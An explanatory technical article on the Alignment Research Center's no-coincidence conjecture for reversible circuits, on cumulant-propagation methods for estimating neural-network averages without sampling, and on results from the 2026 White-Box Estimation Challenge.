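### A conjecture about reversible circuits

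ARC's version is about reversible circuits. Each gate reversibly maps three bits to three bits. One example is the Toffoli gate, which flips its third bit when the first two are both 1, so applying it twice restores the original bits. A reversible circuit C on 3n bits therefore sends each of the 2³ⁿ possible strings to a different string.

P(C) is the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. It has the same form as a safety claim if we think of those inputs as the situations a system might face and those outputs as catastrophes.

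The computational no-coincidence conjecture states that there is a polynomial-time verifier V, which receives a circuit C and an advice string, such that

- for every circuit C that has P, some advice of length polynomial in the size of C makes V accept;
- for 99% of random reversible circuits, no advice makes V accept.

A random circuit here has n² layers of n gates. Each layer groups the 3n wires into threes at random, and each gate is a random choice from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits. ARC doubts that these details matter as long as the circuit is deep enough to mix its bits thoroughly. It also suspects that the advice never needs to be much longer than a description of the circuit.

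### How outrageous is P?

Suppose we treat a random reversible circuit as a completely random rearrangement of the strings. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in n zeros. Each has a chance of about 2⁻ⁿ of producing an output that ends in n zeros, so we expect about 2ⁿ such outputs. If we presume that the inputs behave independently, the probability of getting none is

(1 − 2⁻ⁿ)^(2²ⁿ) ≈ e^(−2ⁿ).

For n = 10, about a million inputs each have a 1 in 1,024 chance of hitting, and the probability that they all miss is e⁻¹⁰²⁴, or about 10⁻⁴⁴⁵.

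Even with a probability this small, not every example is outrageous, because there are so many circuits. With n = 10, ARC's recipe allows about 10⁶⁴⁰⁰ circuits of 1,000 gates each. We would expect about 10⁵⁹⁷⁰ of them to have P by luck alone, and those would need no explanation. But the number of circuits grows much more slowly than 2^(2ⁿ). With n = 20 there are about 10⁵⁶⁰⁰⁰ circuits, and the probability of P is about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵⁰⁰⁰, so luck should not produce a single example. The change from expecting examples by luck to expecting none happens at n = 16. The conjecture is about what happens as n grows, so the small cases do not count against it.

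Very large circuits don't refute it either. For any n, some circuits would have the property by chance once they had around 2ⁿ gates. But V can take time polynomial in the circuit's size, which for circuits this large is enough to try all 2²ⁿ inputs.

Some circuits do have P. For example, a circuit of 3n NOT gates side by side turns n zeros at the end of the input into n ones, and this obvious structure explains why it has P. ARC conjectures that every circuit with P has some structure that explains why, and that a short string is always enough to identify that structure.

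The calculation treats circuits as random rearrangements, which they are not. Gay, He and colleagues (2025) proved part of what it needs in *Pseudorandomness Properties of Random Reversible Circuits*. They showed that if a circuit has a fixed, simple layout, random three-bit gates and enough depth, its outputs on any k different inputs are jointly almost indistinguishable from k different random strings. The case k = 2 implies that the number of outputs ending in n zeros has a mean and a variance of about 2ⁿ each, so by Chebyshev's inequality the probability that there are none is at most about 2⁻ⁿ. This bound is far larger than e^(−2ⁿ), but for large n it is still far below the 1% that the conjecture allows. Cryptographers conjecture that no efficient test can tell such circuits from random rearrangements.

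### Why simpler versions failed

ARC first tried the idea on graphs, where the coincidence was an unusually large number of triangles. A no-coincidence principle held there, but for a fairly uninteresting reason, and ARC concluded that the setting was too simple.

They then turned to ordinary circuits with n input bits and one output bit, and took "C outputs 1 on every input" as the coincidence. This version had two faults. First, random circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates don't behave like random functions. Each layer loses information, and under some natural distributions most deep circuits output the same bit whatever the input, so always outputting 1 is no surprise. Second, V could run the circuit on a few inputs and accept if it saw only 1s. It would accept every circuit with the property, and under a better-chosen distribution it would reject nearly all random ones, without any advice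 or understanding of the circuit.

The next version used circuits with 2n input bits and n output bits, and the coincidence was that C never outputs n zeros. The sampling trick fails here because a random function outputs n zeros on only about one input in 2ⁿ. With n = 100, a verifier could test a billion inputs without finding one that gives n zeros, whether or not the coincidence holds. Circuits could still collapse to constants, but reversible circuits solve this problem because they cannot lose information.

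The choice of gates matters even then. A circuit made only of Toffoli gates always leaves a string of zeros unchanged, so it can never have P. If the conjecture covered only such circuits, a verifier that rejected everything would satisfy it. ARC's recipe avoids this by allowing all 40,320 gates.

### The difference between 99% and 100%

Deciding whether a circuit has P is coNP-hard, as a short reduction shows. Let φ be a logical formula, or any circuit with one output bit, on n variables. Split the 3n bits into three blocks x, y and z of n bits each, and define

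C′(x, y, z) = (x, y, z) if φ(x) = 1, and (x, y, z with every bit flipped) if φ(x) = 0.

Applying C′ twice gives back the original string, so C′ is reversible. An input ends in n zeros when z is all zeros. If x satisfies φ, z stays the same and the output also ends in n zeros; otherwise, the output ends in n ones. So P(C′) holds exactly when φ is unsatisfiable. (A footnote in ARC's post has "satisfiable" here, which must be a mistake.) For the earlier five-variable formula, 20 of the 32 choices of x satisfy φ and y can take 32 values, so 640 of the 1,024 inputs ending in n zeros violate P.

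If the verifier V had to reject every circuit without P, not only 99% of random circuits, then any advice it accepted would certify that the circuit has P. A coNP-hard problem would then be in NP, so NP would equal coNP. Conversely, if NP equals coNP, such certificates exist and V only has to check them. The strengthened conjecture is therefore equivalent to NP = coNP, which ARC's researchers, like most theorists, believe is false.

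The 1% makes V's task much easier, since V only has to detect an unusual feature of a circuit that could conceivably lead to P. For instance, V could accept any circuit in which some gates are far more common than expected by chance. Random circuits almost never have this feature, so V could wrongly accept all those that do and still stay within the 1%.

The conjecture combines a worst-case guarantee with an average-case one. The advice must exist for every circuit with P, even one designed by an adversary, but V only has to reject correctly on average over random circuits. These guarantees are reversed for the short witnesses for random 3-SAT formulas described earlier, which never certify a satisfiable formula but exist only for typical unsatisfiable ones.

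This arrangement is appealing for studying trained networks because nobody can say what distribution they come from, and the conjecture does not need one. If a similar statement holds for neural networks, it covers every network with the surprising property, however it was trained, and uses random networks only as a contrast.

However, V's acceptance does not establish P. Consider a circuit that leaves the first n bits alone and scrambles the other 2n without any discernible pattern. Whether the output ends in n zeros then depends only on those 2n bits. Of their possible settings, 2ⁿ end in n zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of still doing so after the scrambling, so, as with SHA-256, there is about a 37% chance that none does. V has to accept the 37% of these circuits that have P. The only structure to point out is the untouched bits, which all these circuits share, so V will presumably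 accept the other 63% as well. A verifier like this would be poorly suited to checking safety, because it could accept a network whose structure might make it safe but which still fails on some input.

### Raising the 99%

In *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025), Glauber De Bona argued that the 99% rejection rate could be raised closer to 100%, given one extra assumption. The paper starts from a slightly weaker version of the conjecture, in which V must reject 99% of the random circuits that lack P. Jacob Hilton of ARC considers the two versions equivalent as long as only a vanishing fraction of random circuits have P.

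A circuit is a false positive if it lacks P but some advice makes V accept it. That advice and an input that breaks P form a short certificate that the circuit is a false positive, so recognizing false positives is an NP problem. Because recognizing circuits that lack P is NP-complete, some efficient translation f turns false positives into circuits without P and all other circuits into circuits with P. The improved verifier accepts C only if it receives advice that makes V accept C and further advice that makes V accept f(C).

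If C has P, then so does f(C), and suitable advice exists for both. If C is a false positive, then f(C) lacks P, and we can hope that V rejects it. The extra assumption, which De Bona calls Reduction-Regularity, is that in every round some translation f makes V reject f(C) for at least a fixed fraction δ of the remaining false positives C. Each round then removes at least that fraction of the remaining errors.

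The bound on V's running time grows quickly as the target error rate falls. If δ is 10%, reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million takes 88 rounds. If the translation squares the size of its input, the exponent in the bound doubles with each round, and after 88 rounds it has grown by a factor of about 3 × 10²⁶. The bound is still polynomial for any fixed error rate, but it is too large to be useful in practice.

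The assumption is also doubtful. De Bona recognizes that f might preserve the special structure of false positives, but hopes that a translation passing through ordinary logical formulas would remove it. But the final step has to turn a formula back into a reversible circuit, and the reduction above always produces circuits that leave two thirds of their bits unchanged, which a random circuit almost never does. A verifier could accept all such circuits and still satisfy the original conjecture, and then the second check would catch no false positives. Amplification would need a translation whose outputs look much more like random circuits. Hilton sees no particular reason why Reduction-Regularity should hold, though he finds the amplified conjecture plausible.

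### A version for neural networks

ARC is interested in neural networks but used reversible circuits because random networks are harder to handle. In many common designs, a random network gives nearly the same output for every input, much like the collapsing circuits above. Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, worked out which networks avoid this.

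They consider a very wide network with random, normally distributed weights, scaled so that the values at each layer keep a variance of 1. For two inputs, let k be the correlation between the values they produce at the same neuron before the non-linear function σ is applied. The correlation at the next layer is then approximately

c(k) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where z₁ and z₂ are standard normal variables with correlation k. Applying c again and again shows what happens as the network gets deeper. If two inputs start out uncorrelated, the next correlation is c(0) = E[σ(z)]²/E[σ(z)²], which is zero only if σ averages to zero over a standard normal variable.

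For ReLU, the average is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, and c(0) is 1/π. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore have a correlation of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two, and 0.60 after three. The correlation keeps approaching 1, so a deep random ReLU network hardly distinguishes its inputs. If we subtract 1/√(2π) from the ReLU so that its average is zero, correlations shrink instead, and a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.43, then 0.36, then 0.29.

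Dunbar and Aaronson prove that this is the general rule. As depth and width grow together, inputs that are not multiples of one another give nearly independent outputs exactly when σ is non-linear and has zero mean under the normal distribution. One such σ is tanh, an S-shaped curve through the origin. The theorem requires width to grow exponentially with depth, and it relies on an approximation from theoretical physics that neglects small effects of finite width. Any remaining dependence between outputs is only polynomially small, whereas for reversible circuits it is exponentially small.

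With a suitable σ, one can ask ARC's question about networks, where P becomes the property that no input in some large set makes all the outputs negative. The conjecture printed in the paper uses n outputs and the 2ⁿ inputs with entries 1 or −1. Each input gives all-negative outputs with probability about 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect about one such input. Over a third of random networks would then have P, so V could not accept all of them while rejecting 99% of random networks. Aaronson's *Theory and AI Alignment* states the question with 2n input bits and n outputs, which brings the expected number of such inputs back to 2ⁿ and the probability of P back to roughly e^(−2ⁿ).

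Dunbar and Aaronson take no position on whether the neural-network conjecture is true. They suggest that rare behaviour leaves detectable structure in a network if the conjecture is true, and that inscrutable networks may be common if it is false. ARC relies on the no-coincidence principle for its belief that there is a full explanation of why a trained network predicts its training data far better than a random network would. ARC's researchers say they might change direction if the original conjecture turned out to be false for a substantive reason.

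### Luck, secrets and logic

ARC agrees with the objection that some things in mathematics are true by chance. A short computer program might stop after exactly 15,000 steps, and there may be no better explanation than that this is what happens when we run it. But ARC does not count this as an outrageous coincidence. If ten bits are enough to specify a statement, there are about a thousand such statements, and about ten of them should have any given one-in-a-hundred property by luck. The principle applies only when a coincidence is too unlikely for the number of candidates to account for it. In the conjecture, this is determined by comparing e^(−2ⁿ) with the number of circuits.

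Aaronson has the more specific suspicion that a network satisfying P might by default do so for a completely inscrutable reason. Counting arguments do not rule this out, because they show only that circuits with P are not what independent chance would produce. Whatever these circuits have in common may still not fit in a short string that an efficient verifier can use. ARC's researchers have randomly sampled small reversible circuits from those with P, and report that the reason was always obvious from looking at the circuit. This is mildly encouraging, but small circuits have little room for a reason that is hard to find.

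*Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, by a former ARC intern, points out that cryptography can be used to build a circuit that has a surprising property for a good reason nobody can find, or even guess, without a secret key. This does not contradict the conjecture, which requires only that the advice exists, and the advice can include the key, just as it can include an obfuscator's random bits. But it does limit how useful the conjecture could be. Gowers suggests that bigger coincidences tend to be easier to explain, at least on average, and in cryptography that tendency fails by design. Even if ARC is right that explanations exist, the difficulty of finding them for trained networks remains a separate problem.

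The conjecture could also be true for a reason unrelated to explanations. A clever sampling method might satisfy both conditions, as in the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) first version of the conjecture, or the advice might work without describing anything we would call structure. ARC thinks an unsatisfying proof of this kind is more likely than an unsatisfying refutation, and says it would revise the statement if someone found a trivial verifier.

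Finally, the conjecture is unlikely to be settled by proof. It would be true if NP = coNP, so refuting it would show that NP and coNP differ, and therefore that P and NP differ. A family of circuits with short proofs that each one has property P would not alone refute it, because V could accept those proofs as advice. De Bona is inclined to think the conjecture is false, but concludes that proving it false would be rather hard.

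ARC expects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of ZFC, meaning that the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. A proof would have to rule out that some enormous circuit has P by sheer luck, and nothing in the axioms seems to forbid such luck, however implausible it is. *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* likewise says that any sufficiently ambitious form of the principle is probably either false or unprovable, although its author came to see the programme as worthwhile after earlier doubts. ARC still hopes that someone can find a specific verifier that probably works, though the case for that verifier would itself be a heuristic argument.

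As of December 2026, no one seems to have proved or refuted the conjecture. ARC has not worked on it directly for some time, and has concentrated on estimating the average outputs of particular networks, where it can measure how well its methods work.

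## Can estimates made from the weights beat sampling?

ARC conjectures that a good enough analysis of a network never has to do worse than random sampling, and offers algorithms that achieve this for some networks with random weights. The algorithms beat sampling by a large factor on wide, shallow networks of this kind, but currently do worse than sampling on deep ones.

### Three conditions that must hold together

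Suppose the catastrophe detector C outputs 1 only when the assistant's suggestion meets three independent conditions, each of which holds for one project description in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so a tester who runs the assistant and counts catastrophes needs about 10¹⁸ runs to expect even one. The Alignment Research Center points out that a tester who knows about the conditions can estimate the probability of each from about a million runs and multiply the results, which takes about three million runs in all. This estimate is crude because each condition is expected to occur only once in a million runs. With a hundred times as many runs, the typical error of the product falls to about 17%, and direct counting would still need about 10¹¹ times more runs to be as accurate.

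The saving depends entirely on the conditions being independent. If a hidden connection raised the joint probability to 10⁻⁹, the tester's estimate would be too low by a factor of a billion, and three million runs would almost certainly not reveal the mistake. Evidence for independence therefore has to come from how M and C work, and an estimator that presumes independence has to be given the exceptions. In ARC's scheme, the advice π supplies them.

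### The matching sampling principle

ARC's conjecture is called the matching sampling principle (MSP). M_θ(x) now stands for the whole computation, including the detector, and O(…) hides a constant factor. In a first version, the principle says that for every architecture M there is an estimator G, such that for every θ there is an advice string π of length O(|θ|), such that for every tolerance ε > 0 the estimator G

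- runs in time O(Time(M_θ)/ε²);
- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of M_θ(x);
- is mechanistic.

Sampling with 1/ε² runs takes about this much time and has this squared error on average, so G has to be at least as accurate as sampling in the same amount of time.

This version is too easy to satisfy, because π can simply contain the network's average output. ARC's repair is to give the network the second input described earlier, the context c, and to require accuracy on average over random contexts:

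E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε²·E_c[Var_x M_θ(c, x)].

The same π now has to work for every c. If c has 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ averages to estimate, too many for an advice string of the permitted length to list. The repair works only if there are many contexts, because with 20 bits there are only about a million averages, and the advice for a network with a billion weights could list them all.

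The third condition is also essential because, without it, π could supply the seed of a pseudorandom generator that happens to produce a representative list of inputs, and G could run the network on that list and average the results. This would still be sampling, even without any randomness, because it infers unseen outputs from observed ones. "Mechanistic" is defined only informally, so the principle is not yet a precise mathematical statement, and people could disagree about whether a given algorithm satisfies it.

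The principle is average-case in c and x but worst-case in θ, which may be any weights, so it is very ambitious. Wu and colleagues observe that it would let one estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another without having them play, by reasoning from the rules and the strengths of the networks' strategies. In another special case, M treats θ as a computer program and stops it after a million steps. A single G would then have to work for every such program, given the right advice. An estimator for this case would yield one for every other architecture, since any network can be rewritten as a program.

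G is allowed to trust its advice, and sometimes it has to. Imagine that each θ gives a completely different random-looking function, and that somebody has searched through every θ for the one with the most lopsided average. No structure in the function accounts for the imbalance. All π can do is state that θ is an unlucky choice. ARC considers this acceptable, because the search really is the reason for the imbalance. A version with checkable advice would have to give G more time, by a factor of |θ|, to make up for the selection among so many candidates. For a network with a billion weights, that means a billion times more computation. (A variant in which an algorithm must also find π during training comes up later.)

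### Why only match sampling?

The earlier circuit with 100 input bits, of which only the first ten matter, shows why ARC does not ask for more. Suppose the advice points this out and the 1,024 possible outputs look like coin flips. If G has time for m runs, it checks m of the 1,024 cases and counts each of the rest as ½. Its expected squared error is

(1024 − m)/(4 × 1024²),

compared with 1/(4m) for sampling. With m = 10, G's squared error is about a hundred times smaller, and with m = 1,024 the answer is exact. In between, at m = 512, the advantage falls to a factor of four, which is the smallest it ever gets. At that point most of the work consists of looking up outputs that follow no pattern, and understanding the circuit cannot make this much faster.

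ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator that does at least as well as sampling for any weights will do much better than sampling on networks with a lot of structure, such as trained ones. This is plausible, but the principle does not imply it, because an estimator could satisfy every condition above and still do no better than sampling on the networks people care about.

### Cumulants, one layer at a time

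The clearest success so far is with MLPs that have random weights, where the estimator needs no advice. It uses cumulant propagation, which Christiano and his co-authors proposed in 2022 and Wu and colleagues have since made accurate enough to compete with sampling. The algorithm summarizes how the neurons' values are distributed in one layer and uses that summary to calculate one for the next layer, without ever running the network on an input.

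The summary consists of cumulants. The first cumulant of a quantity, κ(X), is its mean. The second, κ(X, Y), is the covariance of two quantities, so κ(X, X) is the variance. The third measures how three quantities vary together beyond what their means and covariances account for. It is defined by

E[XYZ] = κ(X, Y, Z) + κ(X)κ(Y, Z) + κ(Y)κ(X, Z) + κ(Z)κ(X, Y) + κ(X)κ(Y)κ(Z),

and higher cumulants follow the same pattern, with one term for each way of splitting the quantities into groups. For example, let X and Y be independent and each equal to +1 or −1 with probability ½, and let Z = XY. Any two of the three are independent, so all the covariances are zero, but κ(X, Y, Z) = 1. In a normal distribution every cumulant beyond the second is zero, so the higher cumulants describe how far a distribution is from normal.

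The algorithm first sets a maximum order K. The inputs are independent standard normal numbers, so each has variance 1 and all other cumulants are zero. The algorithm then alternates between two steps.

The first step, multiplying by a weight matrix W, is easy. Each new value is a weighted sum of old ones, so its mean is the same weighted sum of the old means. The new covariances are

κ(z_i, z_j) = Σ W_ia W_jb κ(x_a, x_b),

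summed over all a and b, and a cumulant of order k uses k copies of W. This step introduces no new error.

The second step applies the non-linear function, and here the algorithm has to approximate. It replaces the function with a Hermite expansion, a sum of polynomials suited to the normal distribution. If z is a standard normal number, the expansion for ReLU begins

ReLU(z) = 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1) − 0.017(z⁴ − 6z² + 3) + …

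Cutting the expansion off at some degree gives the polynomial of that degree with the smallest mean squared error. If z₁ and z₂ are jointly normal with variance 1 and correlation ρ, the expansion also gives the covariance after the ReLU:

Cov[ReLU(z₁), ReLU(z₂)] = ρ/4 + ρ²/(4π) + ρ⁴/(48π) + …

The algorithm keeps only the leading terms of such series and drops the cumulants it doesn't track. After the last layer, it returns the estimated means.

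### Two neurons by hand

Take a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons,

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂,

which both have variance 1 and have a covariance of 0.6. Let h₁ and h₂ be their values after the ReLU. Each has mean 1/√(2π) = 0.399. Since the average of ReLU(z)² is ½, each has variance ½ − 1/(2π) = 0.341. The leading term of the series puts their covariance at 0.6/4 = 0.15.

If the network's output were h₁ + h₂, the method would give its exact average, 0.798. It makes no error with one hidden layer because it needs only the means. Errors begin with a second non-linear step, so let the output be ReLU(u), where u = h₁ − h₂. The mean of u is zero, and its estimated variance is 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382. For K = 2, the algorithm treats u as normal and estimates the average of ReLU(u) as √0.382 × 0.399 = 0.247. For K = 1, it tracks the means and only the average variance,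 ignoring the covariance, and the same calculation gives 0.329.

The true average is 0.178, so both estimates are poor, though the K = 2 estimate is much better. Part of its remaining error comes from cutting off the series. Using the exact covariance, 0.180, would lower the estimate to 0.227. The rest arises because u is far from normal. Both hidden neurons output zero on 35% of inputs, and u is then exactly zero.

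Both problems shrink in a wide network with random weights. A neuron in the next layer adds up many weakly related values, so its distribution is close to normal. The covariance between two different neurons is typically about 1/√n, where n is the width. For n = 1,000, the covariance is about 0.03, and the first neglected term in the series is 1% of the leading one.

The leading term is inaccurate for variances, because a neuron's correlation with itself is always 1. It would put the variance of h₁ at 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network would not reduce this error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances separately, from a one-dimensional integral, and similarly treat higher cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once. When K is odd, they also track one extra number that summarizes part of the next order, as the average variance does for K = 1. Without these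 two changes, the algorithm's squared error stopped falling as the networks got wider, and the method could no longer compete with sampling. Earlier methods of this type mostly did not go beyond covariances.

### What the theorems guarantee

For a fixed number of layers, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/nᴷ. There are nᴷ cumulants of order K, so working with them soon takes a lot of compute, but those of order three and above can be stored as products of smaller tables. This "factorized" version gives the same answers about n times faster. The compute requirements, leaving out constants, compare as follows.

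| K | Squared error | Cost of the factorized algorithm | Cost of sampling to the same error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/n | n² | n³ |
| 2 | 1/n² | n³ | n⁴ |
| 3 | 1/n³ | n³ | n⁵ |
| 4 | 1/n⁴ | n⁴ | n⁶ |

The table shows the algorithm at its best, when the required error is one that some K just achieves. If the required error is slightly smaller than 1/n³, the algorithm has to use K = 4 and takes time n⁴, while sampling takes barely more than n⁵. Wu and colleagues prove a bound that covers these cases too. For a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the factorized algorithm achieves a squared error of O(ε²) in time O(n/ε²), as long as ε² = O(1/n²), whereas sampling takes O(n²/ε²). For larger errors, the proven bound only matches sampling. Just below an error of 1/n, for instance, the algorithm needs K = 2 and takes time n³, as does sampling.

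These theorems average the error over random weights. The proofs don't rule out a few draws on which the estimate is badly wrong, and the theorems don't cover weights from any other source. The algorithm works because the low-order cumulants of random networks contain nearly all the relevant information. A person or training process choosing the weights could easily make a particular high-order cumulant matter more. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network is random before training starts. The inductive step would be to update the estimator after each step of training, which ARC expects to be much harder.

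### Experiments at width 256

The theorems guarantee an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks, so Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm on ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer. To find the true averages, they ran each network on 2³⁴ random inputs, about 17 billion. With width 256 and four hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling at compute budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, and in some cases needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic for the same error. With two hidden layers, the advantage was about a thousandfold. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of ten at most.

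These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often took longer to run than sampling. ARC attributes this to not having optimized them for the hardware.

The main weakness of the algorithm is that its error grows with depth. With eight hidden layers, the K = 4 version did worse than sampling. In narrow networks, raising K sometimes made the estimates worse. Each layer adds its own approximation error and passes on the errors of earlier layers. Wu and colleagues conjecture that with L hidden layers, the squared error relative to the variance of the output is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly agree. The error of sampling does not grow with depth. Wu and colleagues believe that a mechanistic algorithm with the same property exists, but nobody has found one.

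The method did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, which made the average output a small probability. With K = 3, the algorithm used about as much arithmetic as 5,695 runs of the network. Sampling with that budget is less accurate than always guessing zero once the probability is below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's typical error was under 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller than that, around two in a million, and it beat every alternative they tried until the probabilities were nearly ten thousand times smaller.

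A safety engineer would want this kind of estimate, but the rare event here is a convenient one to estimate. A neuron's value goes above 3 when many small contributions happen to add up, and the shape of the distribution near its centre is a good guide to how often that happens. A model that reacts to one particular trigger has no such smooth tail, so I would not take the result as evidence that the algorithm could find such a trigger.

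Gradient descent can also use the estimates for training, because they vary smoothly with the weights. Wu and colleagues trained a "student" network of width 8 to imitate a random "teacher" of width 16 by minimizing an estimate of the average difference between their outputs. The student learned well, but slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training on sampled inputs, possibly because its weights stopped being random as soon as training began and the estimates then lost their guarantee.

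### Half-spaces and random products

ARC developed related methods for a simpler problem before it turned to deep networks. The problem is to estimate the probability that a random vector x has a non-negative inner product with each of k random directions v₁, …, v_k in n dimensions. This is also the probability that every neuron in a one-layer ReLU network outputs zero. Each condition holds with probability 1/2, so presuming independence gives an estimate of 2⁻ᵏ.

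ARC's algorithm starts with the constant function 1. For each direction in turn, it multiplies its current function by the next half-space condition, which is 1 on one side and 0 on the other, and replaces the product with the best polynomial approximation of degree at most d. Its estimate is the average of the final polynomial. For the two hidden neurons above, with d = 1 and normally distributed inputs, the algorithm approximates the first condition as ½ + 0.399z₁. Multiplying this by the second condition and averaging gives ¼ + 0.6/(2π) = 0.345. The true value is 0.352, while assuming independence gives 0.25.

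For the method to compete with sampling, d must be the largest whole number with nᵈ ≤ 1/ε². A polynomial of that degree has about 1/ε² coefficients, and fitting it by ordinary linear regression takes time proportional to 1/ε⁴, which is too slow. Writing the polynomials in Hermite form reduces this to about 1/ε². Hilton, Robinson and colleagues extended the approach in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* to other problems where the goal is to estimate the average of a product of random functions, such as the fraction of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula or the permanent of a random matrix with entries 1 and −1.

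All these guarantees are again averages over random instances, and they may not hold if the distribution changes even modestly. At the end of 2025, ARC had no general solution for directions drawn from a normal distribution that favours some parts of space over others, or for directions chosen by a learning algorithm.

### A contest in deep networks

In May 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened the White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest to improve on these algorithms. Contestants submitted programs that take the weights of a random ReLU network and estimate each neuron's average value over normally distributed inputs. AIcrowd scored each program by multiplying its squared error on the final layer by the share of the arithmetic-operation budget it used, with lower scores being better. A minimum share prevented programs from winning with poor estimates that used few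 operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to be mechanistic.

The warm-up round used networks with 8 layers of 256 neurons. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the next round kept the same width but had 32 layers, and prizes for the whole contest totaled more than $150,000. The compute budget was enough for about 65,000 runs of each network.

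The best methods in Phase 1 "tended to be based on variations of sampling", according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One team put most of its effort into analytic methods before concluding, in *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, that this was "the wrong branch". The contestants' survey *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that, at this depth, even an algorithm that tracked every covariance and computed each step exactly for normal distributions had 340 times the error of sampling on the same budget.

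The most successful idea was to choose better inputs. Doubling the input to a ReLU network of this kind doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs sampling. Several contestants independently used a set of directions known from coding theory. It has 129 frames of 256 mutually perpendicular directions, arranged so that any two directions from different frames are equally far from perpendicular. With the opposite of each direction included, this gives 66,048 inputs. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes an entry that used most of these frames and scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. The method can run without any randomness, but it is clearly not mechanistic in ARC's sense, because it uses a fixed list of inputs chosen without looking at the network.

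There is little left to gain from such lists. An update to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026) reports a contestant's theorem that, for infinitely wide random networks with 32 layers, no fixed list of up to 66,048 inputs can improve on the full set of frames by more than about 0.02%, even if the inputs are given unequal non-negative weights. Further progress has to come from more efficient computation or from using the network's weights. Team Puffi's entry, one of the best published, used the network's weights to calculate the averages at the ninth layer analytically. It then compared them with the sampled averages there and used the difference to correct the result at the final layer, which reduced the squared error by 17.6%. The team's purely analytic estimator had less than a quarter of the error of ARC's algorithm with K = 3, but it still did worse than ordinary sampling.

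For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks four times wider and half as deep, explicitly to make cumulant methods more competitive. This lowered the ratio of depth to width, L/n, from 1/8 to 1/64, which is the ratio in Wu and colleagues' main experiment. If their conjecture about depth is right, the bound on the squared error for K = 3 fell by a factor of about 500.

Analytic methods then did far better than sampling. In *Everything we tried*, the contestant 504aldo published an entry that ranked about tenth in September. Anthropic's Claude wrote the code under 504aldo's direction. ARC's own algorithm with K = 3 would have needed almost four times the computing budget, but 504aldo noticed that the ReLU step uses only two small parts of the table of third cumulants, and found ways to calculate them with less computation. The entry also approximates part of the fourth cumulant, which halved the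 error with almost no extra computation. The scores below can be compared only within a column.

| Method | Phase 1 score (256 wide, 32 layers) | Phase 2 score (1,024 wide, 16 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Evenly spread directions (skye_nygaard) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| Evenly spread directions with an analytic correction (Team Puffi) | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | |
| ARC's covariance propagation (K = 2) | | 3.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
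| Third cumulants and part of the fourth (Team Puffi; 504aldo) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The same general approach was about two and a half times worse than ordinary sampling in Phase 1 and about 200 times better in Phase 2. Part of that improvement came from a faster way of multiplying matrices, which cut 504aldo's computation by about 30%, rather than from a better analysis of the network. Combining the approach with sampling helped little by comparison. An entry described in *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), which mixed three parts covariance propagation with one part sampling, scored 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

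504aldo's approximation to the fourth cumulant uses one constant for each layer, fitted to eight example networks. Team Puffi's analytic estimator also relies on fitted constants. Such an estimator assumes that new networks resemble the examples, though not that a network's unseen outputs resemble its seen ones. This assumption is reasonable in a contest where every network comes from the same distribution, but it would be much riskier for a trained network, especially one that might be unusual in the respect we care about. For a separate set of prizes, ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or on fine-tuned constants, according to its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*.

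Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and AIcrowd does not seem to have published the final results by early December. The contestants at the top of the leaderboard in September had not explained their methods. Their errors were slightly smaller than 504aldo's, and they used about 15% of the budget instead of 25%. These entries probably did not rely mainly on sampling, because ordinary sampling was far behind and 504aldo found that the sampling variants that won Phase 1 were no longer competitive.

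## How well do the methods work on trained networks?

Every network in the contest had random weights, but developers want to check trained networks, and there is much less evidence that the methods work on those. ARC has more or less explained networks with up to 32 weights, solved part of the problem for networks with a single trained layer, and made rough estimates for small language models.

### Why random weights are the easy case

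In a wide random network, each neuron adds up many weakly related values, so cumulant propagation can ignore all but the simplest correlations. But gradient descent adjusts the weights so that neurons work together, which can create correlations of any order.

In an MLP with random hidden weights, a second ReLU at the output, many inputs and a wide enough hidden layer, training can find output weights that make the value before the last ReLU almost exactly x₁x₂x₃x₄, the product of four of the inputs. This product has mean 0 and variance 1. But the K = 2 algorithm from the previous section estimates a variance close to 0, because it keeps only the leading term of the covariance between two hidden neurons, and these output weights make the leading terms cancel. The true variance comes entirely from the terms it drops, which hardly matter in a random network.

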